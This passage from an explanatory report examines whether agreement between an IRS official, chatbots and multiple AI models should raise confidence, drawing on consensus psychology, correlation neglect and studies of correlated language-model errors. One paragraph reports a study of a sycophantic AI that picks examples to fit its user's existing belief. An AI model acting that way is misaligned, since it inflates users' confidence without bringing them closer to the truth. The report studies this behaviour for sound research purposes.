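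None of these studies shows that an official and a chatbot gave the same answer because both had relied on the same page. They do show that AI models learn from and cite government pages, and the IRS originally built its online tool for phone staff. So it is quite plausible that the bakery owner's two answers share a source, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

### When the official has used an AI

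The dependence can also run the other way, with an official's answer depending on an AI's. The IRS increasingly uses AI, including to answer taxpayers' questions, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026). GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and classed 24 of them as taxpayer services. Many were still in development. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 49 of the 126 were in operation and that taxpayers had about 25 million sessions with IRS chatbots and voicebots during the previous year's filing season.

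Someone who phones the IRS may therefore speak to a machine without reaching an official. A voicebot can read out approved text, much as Emma displays it, without composing its own answers. If the bakery owner's first answer came from such a voicebot, the IRS's published guidance would most likely be the link between that answer and her chatbot's.

The bakery owner spoke to a person, so the tools that IRS staff use are more relevant. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports that the IRS has deployed software that answers employees' questions. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the agency planned to use AI agents to search for information and summarise cases in its legal office, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers resolve problems. The IRS had lost about a quarter of its workforce that year, so the remaining staff had an obvious reason to want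 such help. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that revenue agents, who carry out audits, can have an AI write the first draft of an audit report, which they then review and finish.

None of this shows that the people who answer the phones ask an AI about callers' deductions, but the agency's rules may allow them to. TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) quotes a report that staff must not enter sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools and shouldn't use them to make binding determinations. An answer over the phone isn't binding, and an official could ask about test kitchens in general without naming the caller. Other parts of the policy might still forbid this.

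There is even less evidence here about private advisers. TaxProf Blog ran an advertisement for software described as doing hours of research in seconds and instantly drafting tax professionals' communications. The advertisement shows that companies sell such tools, but not how many accountants rely on them or how carefully they check the results. An accountant who uses one might still add a lot by knowing the client's circumstances or rejecting a bad draft.

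An official who never uses AI could still read a web page that an AI helped to write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, AI had written or edited 5.8% of the pages on .gov sites in a large public web archive, compared with 29.5% of those on .com sites. The estimate covers all kinds of government pages, not just guidance, and an official may have checked every word of an AI-edited page. But if a mistake got through, the official on the phone and the bakery owner's chatbot could both repeat it and cite the government as their source.

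## Whether people notice that sources share an origin

If the official and the chatbot took their answers from the same web page, their agreement should add little to the bakery owner's confidence. She can allow for this only if she notices or suspects that the answers share an origin. Psychologists have tested whether people notice shared origins, mostly using journalists, experts and social media users as the sources. Their results conflict, partly because some experiments made the shared origin much more obvious than others did.

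### The illusion of consensus

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 people. In the first, people read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. Four predicted that it would keep improving and one predicted that it wouldn't. Each article named one expert as its source, in blue underlined text that looked like a web link.

In the true-consensus group, the four hopeful articles cited four different experts. In the false-consensus group, all four cited the same expert. A third group read just one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

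People who saw the true consensus were 15 points more confident than those who read one article on each side, and people who saw the false consensus were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yousif and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus, in which one source repeated many times convinces people as much as several independent sources do. The readers had noticed the names of the cited experts and could pick them out of a list, and the result was the same among those who did so perfectly.

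Perhaps readers thought that an economist whom four journalists had chosen must be unusually good. To make this less likely, the second experiment replaced the journalists' articles with essays about a Swedish tax policy, written by students who lacked the expertise to check their sources. Every supporting essay also contained the same six facts, so four essays gave people no more information than one. In the third experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In the fourth, the researchers asked people beforehand whether articles that cite different sources are more believable than articles that all cite the same one. Half said yes, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the single source.

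The table shows how much each kind of consensus raised confidence, compared with reading one article or essay on each side.

| What people read | Four different sources | One source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| Articles on Japan, after identifying the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
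| Articles on Japan, only people who had said different sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| Articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

The fourth row is weak evidence for Yousif and colleagues' interpretation that people fall for the illusion even when they know better. Its comparison between the two kinds of consensus involves only 79 people, and their ratings varied so much that the gap would have had to be about 13 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed gap was 6 points, so these people may well have discounted the repeated expert a little.

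The fifth experiment had a very different result. Its sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen a bear on their school's campus. When all the articles reporting a bear relied on the same student, they raised confidence by only 4 points, which was not significant. People can therefore discount a repeated source, at least when the question is whether somebody saw something.

There may be a sensible reason why the results for economic forecasts differ from those for bears. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, point out that several economists may all have relied on the same data, so readers may not have believed that the four experts were independent. Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling, which suggests that this could matter a lot. As a rough guide, if the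 experts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula would make four of them worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent experts. Readers who thought this way would have been right to treat the two kinds of consensus almost alike, but wrong to gain so much confidence from either.

FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a failed student project reported in a 2023 paper by Boyce and colleagues that covers eleven years of such projects. The entry doesn't include the figures, so the failure could mean either that people discounted the repeated expert or that neither kind of consensus raised their confidence. One failed student project is a reason for some caution about the original result, but Yousif and colleagues had successfully repeated their own third experiment, and other researchers have since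 found similar insensitivity with different materials.

### Restaurants and television channels

Mercier and Miton (2019) found that people do take shared sources into account. *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) compares this study's design with that of Yousif and colleagues. Mercier and Miton's participants read three friends' low opinions of a restaurant. In one version, each friend also mentioned hearing from the same person that the place was disappointing. Participants gave the friends' opinions less weight in that version.

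Sulik and colleagues object that the two versions differ in more than one way. A friend who says only that the restaurant isn't great has presumably eaten there, while a friend who mentions Peter may be passing on hearsay. People might trust hearsay less without considering that the three friends share a source. Mercier and Miton think that human minds evolved to pay attention to hearsay, so they may see this as part of the explanation. But the objection still limits what their result implies for other kinds of shared source.

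It could also make the chatbot's wording important. A chatbot that begins with "according to the IRS" is openly passing on someone else's view, as the friends did with Peter's, but if it states the same rule as its own conclusion, the bakery owner has no sign that the rule came from the IRS.

Sulik and colleagues then ran an experiment that avoided the problem. They recruited 200 people, who estimated a fictional candidate's chance of becoming mayor, saw the opinions of five cartoon townspeople, and estimated again. The townspeople got all their information from television, and each was shown next to the channel they were watching. In one election the five watched four different channels, while in the other four of them watched the same channel and the fifth watched another.

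Participants moved towards the townspeople's opinion by about the same share of the distance in both cases. The estimated difference was −0.01, with a range of uncertainty from about −0.06 to 0.04. Describing the channels as randomly assigned, rather than chosen by the townspeople, also made no detectable difference. Since participants could see the shared channel at a glance, long and tiring articles can't be the only reason people miss such links.

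Even so, the test was fairly easy. It compared four channels with two, rather than one. Channels covering the same local election might well report the same polls, and participants who suspected this would have had little reason to be more impressed by four.

### Making the link plain

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tried to remove this kind of doubt. As Alister and colleagues describe the study, participants read social media posts about a fictional election. Four posts reported polls that predicted a win for one candidate, and a fifth reported the opposite. The four posts cited either one polling company or four different ones. This time, people found the posts more convincing when they cited four companies.

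Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports that the researchers chose polls for this test because most people have some idea of how they work, and that the posts made it clear that the pollsters had worked separately and used different data. A later paper from the same group reports that independent sources had an advantage only when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence. Some people also thought that a single expert cited in so many posts must be especially credible.

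Alister and colleagues tested whether people make the same distinction on a wider range of topics. In each of three experiments, just over 100 people rated twelve claims, such as "Narcissists are more politically engaged", before and after reading four posts that agreed with each other. In the first experiment, four people each gave an opinion and shared a news story about a university study or an expert's view. Whether they all shared the same story or four different ones made no difference to how far readers changed their minds. It also made no difference in the second experiment, in which one person wrote all four posts.

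In the third experiment, the people posting shared the university's or expert's own post and made clear, with phrases such as "Having read about this study", that it had shaped their opinion. Alister and colleagues conclude that readers took the shared source into account this time. They argue that when posts don't make this influence clear, ignoring a shared source is often sensible, because people share links that support what they already believe, sometimes without reading them. So four people who link to the same study may have reached their opinions in different ways.

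The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared statistical models using a score on which lower is better. In the third experiment, a model that included independence scored 11,253, and a simpler one that left it out scored 11,255. In the first, the simpler model scored better by one point. Independent sources also changed people's minds more when the posts supported a claim, as they should, but oddly, the single repeated source seemed to have more influence when the posts opposed it.

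Averages like these may combine people who behave quite differently. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), a later study by Alister and others, had 78 US adults judge 60 claims each, enough to analyze each person's responses separately. Most were insensitive to whether the posts shared sources, while 23%, or about 18 people, consistently favored a consensus from independent sources. Agreement was also more persuasive on claims that seemed to have a definite true answer. If people think of tax rules this way, agreement about a deduction could be especially convincing.

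### Hearing the same thing ten times

Most of these experiments used only four agreeing sources. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten. Participants first read one post in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. They then read three more rounds of three favourable posts and rated their agreement after each round. Every post came from a different news outlet, but one group saw a new expert each time while the other saw the same expert throughout.

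After the first round, when everyone had read four favourable posts, confidence had risen similarly in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment found the same pattern with posts opposing the crops. The analysis covered 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second, and excluded 35 who failed checks on what they had read. Some checks concerned the experts' names, so the results mostly describe people who had noticed who was speaking.

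Connor Desai and colleagues take this as evidence that people distinguish between the two kinds of consensus once the repetition becomes obvious. But people who saw the same expert repeatedly kept the confidence they had gained from the first few repeats and only stopped gaining more. The bakery owner hears only two answers, so she is still in the range where repetition raised confidence almost as much as independent support did.

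Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and two AI models classified the explanations. When asked to imagine the other arrangement, participants strongly favoured different experts over one repeated expert. As in the fourth experiment by Yousif and colleagues, many people seem to hold the right principle, so part of the difficulty is applying it to the posts in front of them.

### Surer of less accurate answers

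Dependent advice can mislead people. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some saw estimates drawn independently, and others saw estimates drawn in a way that made them depend on one another. People could end up more confident in their less accurate judgments.

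For example, suppose a sandwich has 500 calories and someone guesses 400. Three independent advisers guess 350, 520 and 640. Their guesses average 503, but they are so far apart that none inspires much confidence. Three dependent advisers guess 390, 400 and 420. These guesses look much more convincing, but they average 403 and leave the person almost as wrong as before. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people notice how consistent the advice is but neglect why it is consistent.

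The dependent advisers in this example agree with both each other and the person. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, object that the same was true in the original study, so either kind of agreement could have raised people's confidence. To separate the two, they added a third condition in which the dependent advice was consistent but far from the person's estimate. In the sandwich example, the advisers might guess 620, 630 and 650.

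Their results supported half of the original explanation. How much people's accuracy improved depended on whether the advisers were independent, but people's confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to their first estimate. This fits the earlier distance experiment by Schultze and colleagues, in which the nearest advice raised confidence most even with only one adviser.

The distinction is hard to apply to the bakery owner because she took her first answer from the official, so a chatbot answer that matches the official's also matches hers. If Wanzel and colleagues are right, the same two answers would reassure her less had she started out convinced that the kitchen didn't qualify.

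Agreement can also improve people's opinion of the sources themselves. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK. Participants thought informants who agreed were more accurate and more competent, even when participants knew nothing else about them. The effect was weaker when the informants shared a systematic bias. So people sometimes give agreement less weight, but the bakery owner could allow for a shared bias only if she knew about it.

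### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists call a closely related mistake correlation neglect: treating dependent sources as if they were independent. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann as evidence that people systematically make this mistake when they combine information from several sources. Amin and colleagues then work out how the mistake would affect a person who consults an AI that knows some of the same facts that person does.

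Suppose that ten equally informative facts bear on the test kitchen. An accountant knows all ten and a chatbot knows three of them, so the chatbot has nothing to add. If all ten facts favour the deduction and together justify being 76% sure, the odds are about 3.2 to 1. An accountant who treats the chatbot's yes as new evidence counts three facts twice, as if there were thirteen:

odds = 3.2^(13/10) ≈ 4.5

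That is a probability of about 82%, although the accountant has learned nothing.

Double-counting can also lead to wrong decisions when the facts point in different directions, because the three shared facts get too much influence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, gives a formula for this effect. With these numbers, an accountant who would be right on 76% of questions without the chatbot would be right on about 75% after consulting it. Double-counting therefore does little harm to accuracy here, and mainly distorts the accountant's sense of how likely a mistake is.

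In Amin and colleagues' model, an AI that shares few facts with its user always helps. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the user's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. If the overlap is very high, it is best for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

The nearest real test with an AI is a medical experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Patients' clinical histories, which the AI had not seen, did improve the radiologists' assessments.

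Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The radiologists knew that the AI had analysed the same image, so knowing that two assessments share a source evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will allow for it.

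Kong and colleagues analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then answered again with help from a chatbot. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap between the AI's evidence and the workers' own, but did not show how much of it the workers recognised, partly because the overlap was small. Workers already had an estimated share of only about 7% of the AI's evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama 3.1, a smaller model. The share would presumably be much higher for two answers based on the same IRS booklet.

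The workers also gave the chatbot only about 0.285 of the weight that its accuracy justified. Some of this apparent distrust may reflect ignorance, because Kong and colleagues calculated the ideal weight from the chatbot's accuracy on each question, which the workers couldn't see. But distrust can partly make up for correlation neglect. In the earlier example, with a 70% accurate official and an 80% accurate chatbot that had a 50% chance of repeating the official, two yeses justified being 78% sure, while someone who ignored the possible copying would be 90% sure. If that person also gave the chatbot only 0.285 of its normal weight, the calculation would be:

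odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.2)^0.285 ≈ 3.5

That gives 78%, so the two mistakes happen to cancel out with these numbers. They don't cancel out if the chatbot says no. A no should lower the bakery owner's confidence to 37%, as before, but with the reduced weight she would still be 61% sure that the kitchen qualified. A general distrust of chatbots would protect her from being falsely reassured by a yes, but it would also lead her to dismiss a no, which is more informative.

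What a source says can also depend on the person consulting it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an AI that chooses examples to fit what its user already believes. If the user treats them as a fair sample, each one increases her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. This can happen even if she reasons perfectly, because her mistake is in what she assumes about how the examples were chosen. If the bakery owner asked such an AI for cases of home kitchens that had qualified, she might count five agreeable examples as five pieces of evidence, even though the AI had picked them all to match her belief.

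### An official and a chatbot

None of these experiments tests whether people notice that a human adviser and an AI share a source. The radiologists and the ChatBench workers combined an AI's evidence with their own. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people changed their opinions on factual questions fastest when a majority of AI agents agreed, but it didn't test whether they would notice a shared source. Any conclusion about the bakery owner's two advisers therefore extrapolates from research on journalists, friends and pollsters.

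That research suggests that people do best when they can see that the sources' opinions came from a shared source, as when the friends had all heard from Peter or the reports of the bear all came from one student. Alister and colleagues also cite a 1987 study by Harkins and Petty in which people who learned that several advisers had sat on the same committee gave them no more weight than a single adviser. A simple structure probably helps too, because it is easier to see that one eyewitness can't count as four than to work out how much data four economists share.

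Reminders seem less effective. In the third experiment by Yousif and colleagues, people had to identify the sources just before rating their confidence, and the repeated expert was still nearly as persuasive as four different ones. The reminder may have helped slightly, since people discounted the repeated expert somewhat once the researchers excluded the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

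The bakery owner would usually see the source of only one of the two answers. Her chatbot might cite an IRS page, but officials on the phone don't necessarily mention which booklet or decision tree they are using. She would have to ask, or know enough about the tax office to guess. Even the chatbot's citation could be ambiguous, because a link below an answer doesn't prove the answer came from that page.

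Her advisers also look less alike than five newspapers do. One is a person at a government agency and the other is a commercial computer program, so she might assume that they reached their answers separately. Or she might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a chatbot's independent analysis of the court decisions because she believes that chatbots only repeat official websites. Nobody has tested which assumption people tend to make.

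If the bakery owner told the chatbot what the official had said, she knows about the link because she created it. The case is then nearly as simple as the restaurant story, with the official in Peter's place. But Julia openly credits Peter, whereas the chatbot may reply with a page of tax analysis that never mentions the call. The bakery owner would then have to remember what she typed and realise that it could have influenced the answer.

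If she left the family breakfasts out of both conversations, both answers would rely on her own incomplete description. She would then be the common source, which is even harder to notice. In the experiments on shared sources, participants judged links among other people. They never had to recognise that several advisers agreed because the participants themselves had given them all the same faulty account.

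A small change to the existing designs would test this directly. Participants could read an official's answer that names an IRS booklet, then a chatbot's answer that agrees and cites the same booklet, a set of court decisions, or nothing. If citing the booklet raised their confidence as much as citing the court decisions, even though they remembered which source the chatbot had cited, the illusion of consensus would extend to an official and an AI. Another group could write the question to the chatbot themselves, which would show whether people recognise when their own wording links the two answers.

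## Asking several AI systems

After hearing from the official and one chatbot, the bakery owner could put the same question to one or more other chatbots. Some products already do this for users. Microsoft's Model Council runs a question through both OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, then summarises where their reports agree and differ. The company tells users they can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence". How much more confident they should be depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

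### How people respond to a panel of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to one, three or five AIs. Their 348 participants, from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions on the income, reoffending or dating task. In the main study, 260 of them saw the AIs' predictions one after another.

On the income task, average accuracy was significantly higher with three AIs (0.737) than with one (0.706), but five AIs gave no significant gain over one. The dating task showed the same pattern, with median accuracy increasing from 0.64 with one AI to 0.68 with three. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from five AIs.

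These gains are smaller than a majority vote would have produced if the AIs' errors had been independent. Each AI was right 70% of the time, so with independent errors the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five.

Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how people with three AIs responded when the majority contradicted their first answer. The last two columns cover only questions where that first answer was correct.

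| Task | Switched, all three AIs agreed | Switched, AIs split two to one | Kept a correct answer, all three agreed | Kept a correct answer, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one of the five AIs disagreed with the others, switching fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The fall on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. When the AIs split three to two, people's accuracy didn't improve on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even split confused people.

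Some participants described social pressure, and one said that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". Others said they were just counting votes. In a second study, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, which makes it less likely that people followed the panel mainly because it felt like a group of people.

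### Whether following the panel is overreliance

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that high consensus "fostered overreliance". On individual questions this is accurate, because people on the income task gave up 79% of their correct answers when all three AIs were wrong. But they had no way of knowing which unanimous answers were wrong, and unanimous advice was usually right. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree:

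0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

Following advice that accurate is sensible, even though it will occasionally lead someone to abandon a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba say the "overreliance" contributed to higher accuracy. On the reoffending and dating tasks, people became significantly more accurate after seeing unanimous advice.

They did not become more accurate on the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba think this was because their first answers to those questions were already good. There may be another reason. Advice can be right on most questions and still be unreliable on the few where it contradicts the person, and those are the only ones where switching matters. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the unanimous AIs were right in these disagreements. People adopted 90% of the correct advice, kept 21% of their own correct answers, and ended up right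 57% of the time. If s is the share of disagreements in which the AIs were right, then:

0.90 × s + 0.21 × (1 − s) = 0.57

This gives s ≈ 0.52, or about half. The estimate is rough because the three averages don't all cover the same people. If it is close to correct, people who switched 84% of the time gained almost nothing by switching, and "overreliance" is a fairer description of the income task than of the other two.

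Unlike chatbots, each of these AIs was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases using a series of questions about them. A language model only wrote the explanations. The researchers trained many trees and kept the 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. They wanted a set whose members often gave different answers on individual cases, which was a good way to study how people respond to disagreement. But nobody selects commercial chatbots for their differences, so agreement among them may be weaker evidence that an answer is right.

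### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If each had picked a wrong option at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

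More accurate models had more of their mistakes in common. According to the researchers' statistical analysis of the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The figure would be about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Another possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Either way, the finding is a problem for someone comparing answers from two of the best chatbots. Today's models are much more accurate than the ones in this study, but if the pattern still holds, their mistakes will overlap even more.

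The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to "Can I deduct this?", because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. For such questions, it matters how often both models are wrong about the same one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which by the effective-number formula makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same measure to ten models that judged the quality of AI answers, and finds them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models.

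### Majority votes

A person with answers from several AI systems might go with the majority. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on ten areas of law, including tax, and did not let them search the web.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers don't compare this with a chance rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% in the earlier study. The majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but on many of them the majority outvoted it.

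The 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study had an average score of only about 0.746, and a majority vote among them beat 11 of the 15. Someone who picked one at random would therefore usually have done better to go with the majority, whereas someone already using one of the top four would have done slightly worse. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

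Asking more models can't make up for missing information. Several of the hardest questions were about a government resolution whose text the researchers hadn't supplied, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Leaving out the family breakfasts would cause the same problem.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate how reliable the models would be in an ordinary chat. The models averaged 0.80 on the multiple-choice tax questions, one of their better areas. When they had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness across all areas, and only about half of the legal sources they cited were correct. Written answers are also harder to count as votes, since two chatbots can both answer yes but attach different conditions.

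Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong about a question, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, but the result is consistent with the earlier simulation of fourteen advisers. The rate was 12.7% when models answered graduate-level science questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

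Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best single one. When combining helped, the gain came from models that failed on different questions, and just adding more models did little.

### Chatbots from different companies

Choosing chatbots from different companies is one way to look for models that fail on different questions, but the evidence suggests that it helps less than people might hope. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong option by about 2 percentage points among the 71 models and 7 among the 349.

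*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes a small comparison on 46 graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was smaller and not statistically significant.

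*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied the question on a larger scale, with 15 models from five families (series of related models, such as Llama or Qwen) judging whether claims were true. To compare families, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

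The formula for shared errors helps to explain why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 9.8% of them (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept about 6.8%. So the bakery owner may gain more by choosing two accurate chatbots than two from different companies.

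Two models may also agree on a false claim because both tend to answer yes. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no answers, two models both accepted about 30% of the false claims on average. Correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes too often reduced this to about 13%. Even then, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, which involved drawing conclusions from texts, answering yes-or-no questions and judging film reviews. On simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, the share was below 3%. A chatbot might therefore be quite dependable on a filing deadline but much less so on whether a passage of guidance covers a particular kitchen.

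These models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current chatbots. But a tendency to answer yes would matter a lot to someone who asks two chatbots "Can I deduct this?"

### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for a single model across all the questions. If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the improvement may reflect easier questions, but a user who can't tell which questions are easy can still take a unanimous answer as more likely to be right.

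Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly can be much less informative than asking several chatbots. Ding analysed data from 53 students who had put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On about three-quarters of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than its overall error rate of 52%. Consistency was a better sign of accuracy in a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, when the students asked it to reason step by step. Its highly consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

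Although agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, Ding found it reasonably useful for deciding when to stop asking the same model. A rule that stopped once a clear majority had formed needed 60% fewer answers on average, with no increase in errors.

A second model can also catch mistakes that the first one makes confidently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran one model's answers through another and measured how unlikely the words were according to the second model. They tested how well this measure separated wrong answers from right ones, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a broad test of knowledge, this measure averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. The models were small, and ordinary chatbot users can't see these probabilities.

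Asking several AI systems is most valuable when their answers disagree. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. In the project it reports, a faulty translation had already passed as correct when the researchers tried a second model because of its cost and got a different result.

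In the bakery owner's case, with the accuracies assumed earlier (70% for the official and 80% for a chatbot), a plain yes from the official and a yes from one independent chatbot justify being 90% sure. A yes from a second, equally accurate chatbot would raise this to 97% if that chatbot were independent of both.

Now suppose that the two chatbots are still independent of the official, but are both wrong on 10% of questions, instead of the 4% that independence from each other would imply. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, close to the one Kohli measured. They are then both right on 70% of questions, so after two yeses:

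odds that the kitchen qualifies = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.70 / 0.10) ≈ 16.3

That is a probability of about 94%, so the second chatbot's yes adds only 4 points. If it answers no instead, the two chatbots' answers cancel out, because each is equally likely to be right. Her probability then falls 20 points, back to the 70% that the official's answer justified.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants seem to have reacted more strongly to agreement than to disagreement. On the income task, their average confidence rose by 0.51 points when three AIs agreed and fell by only 0.21 when the AIs were split. The other two tasks showed a similar pattern. As in the self-diagnosis study, this doesn't prove they made a mistake, because some people were by then rating their confidence in a different answer. But someone who reacted this way to two chatbots could become too confident when the second agreed with the first,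 and take too little notice when it disagreed.

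## Ways of checking that keep the sources separate

A second chatbot adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Another approach is to get each answer without letting one influence the other, and decide beforehand what to do if they differ. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, mostly with medical cases and online tasks, but nobody has tested it with a tax official and a chatbot.

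### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that all their errors are independent. Then:

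accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the correct side. If officials are right 70% of the time and the chatbot 80%, as in the earlier examples, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. That is better than one official or the chatbot alone, but it requires asking a second official on 38% of questions.

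How much confidence the final answer deserves depends on which sources agree. If the first official and the chatbot agree, they are right 90% of the time. If they disagree and the second official sides with the chatbot, the answer is right 80% of the time. If the second official sides with the first, it is right only 58% of the time, because the chatbot is more accurate than either official and their combined evidence is only slightly stronger than its answer.

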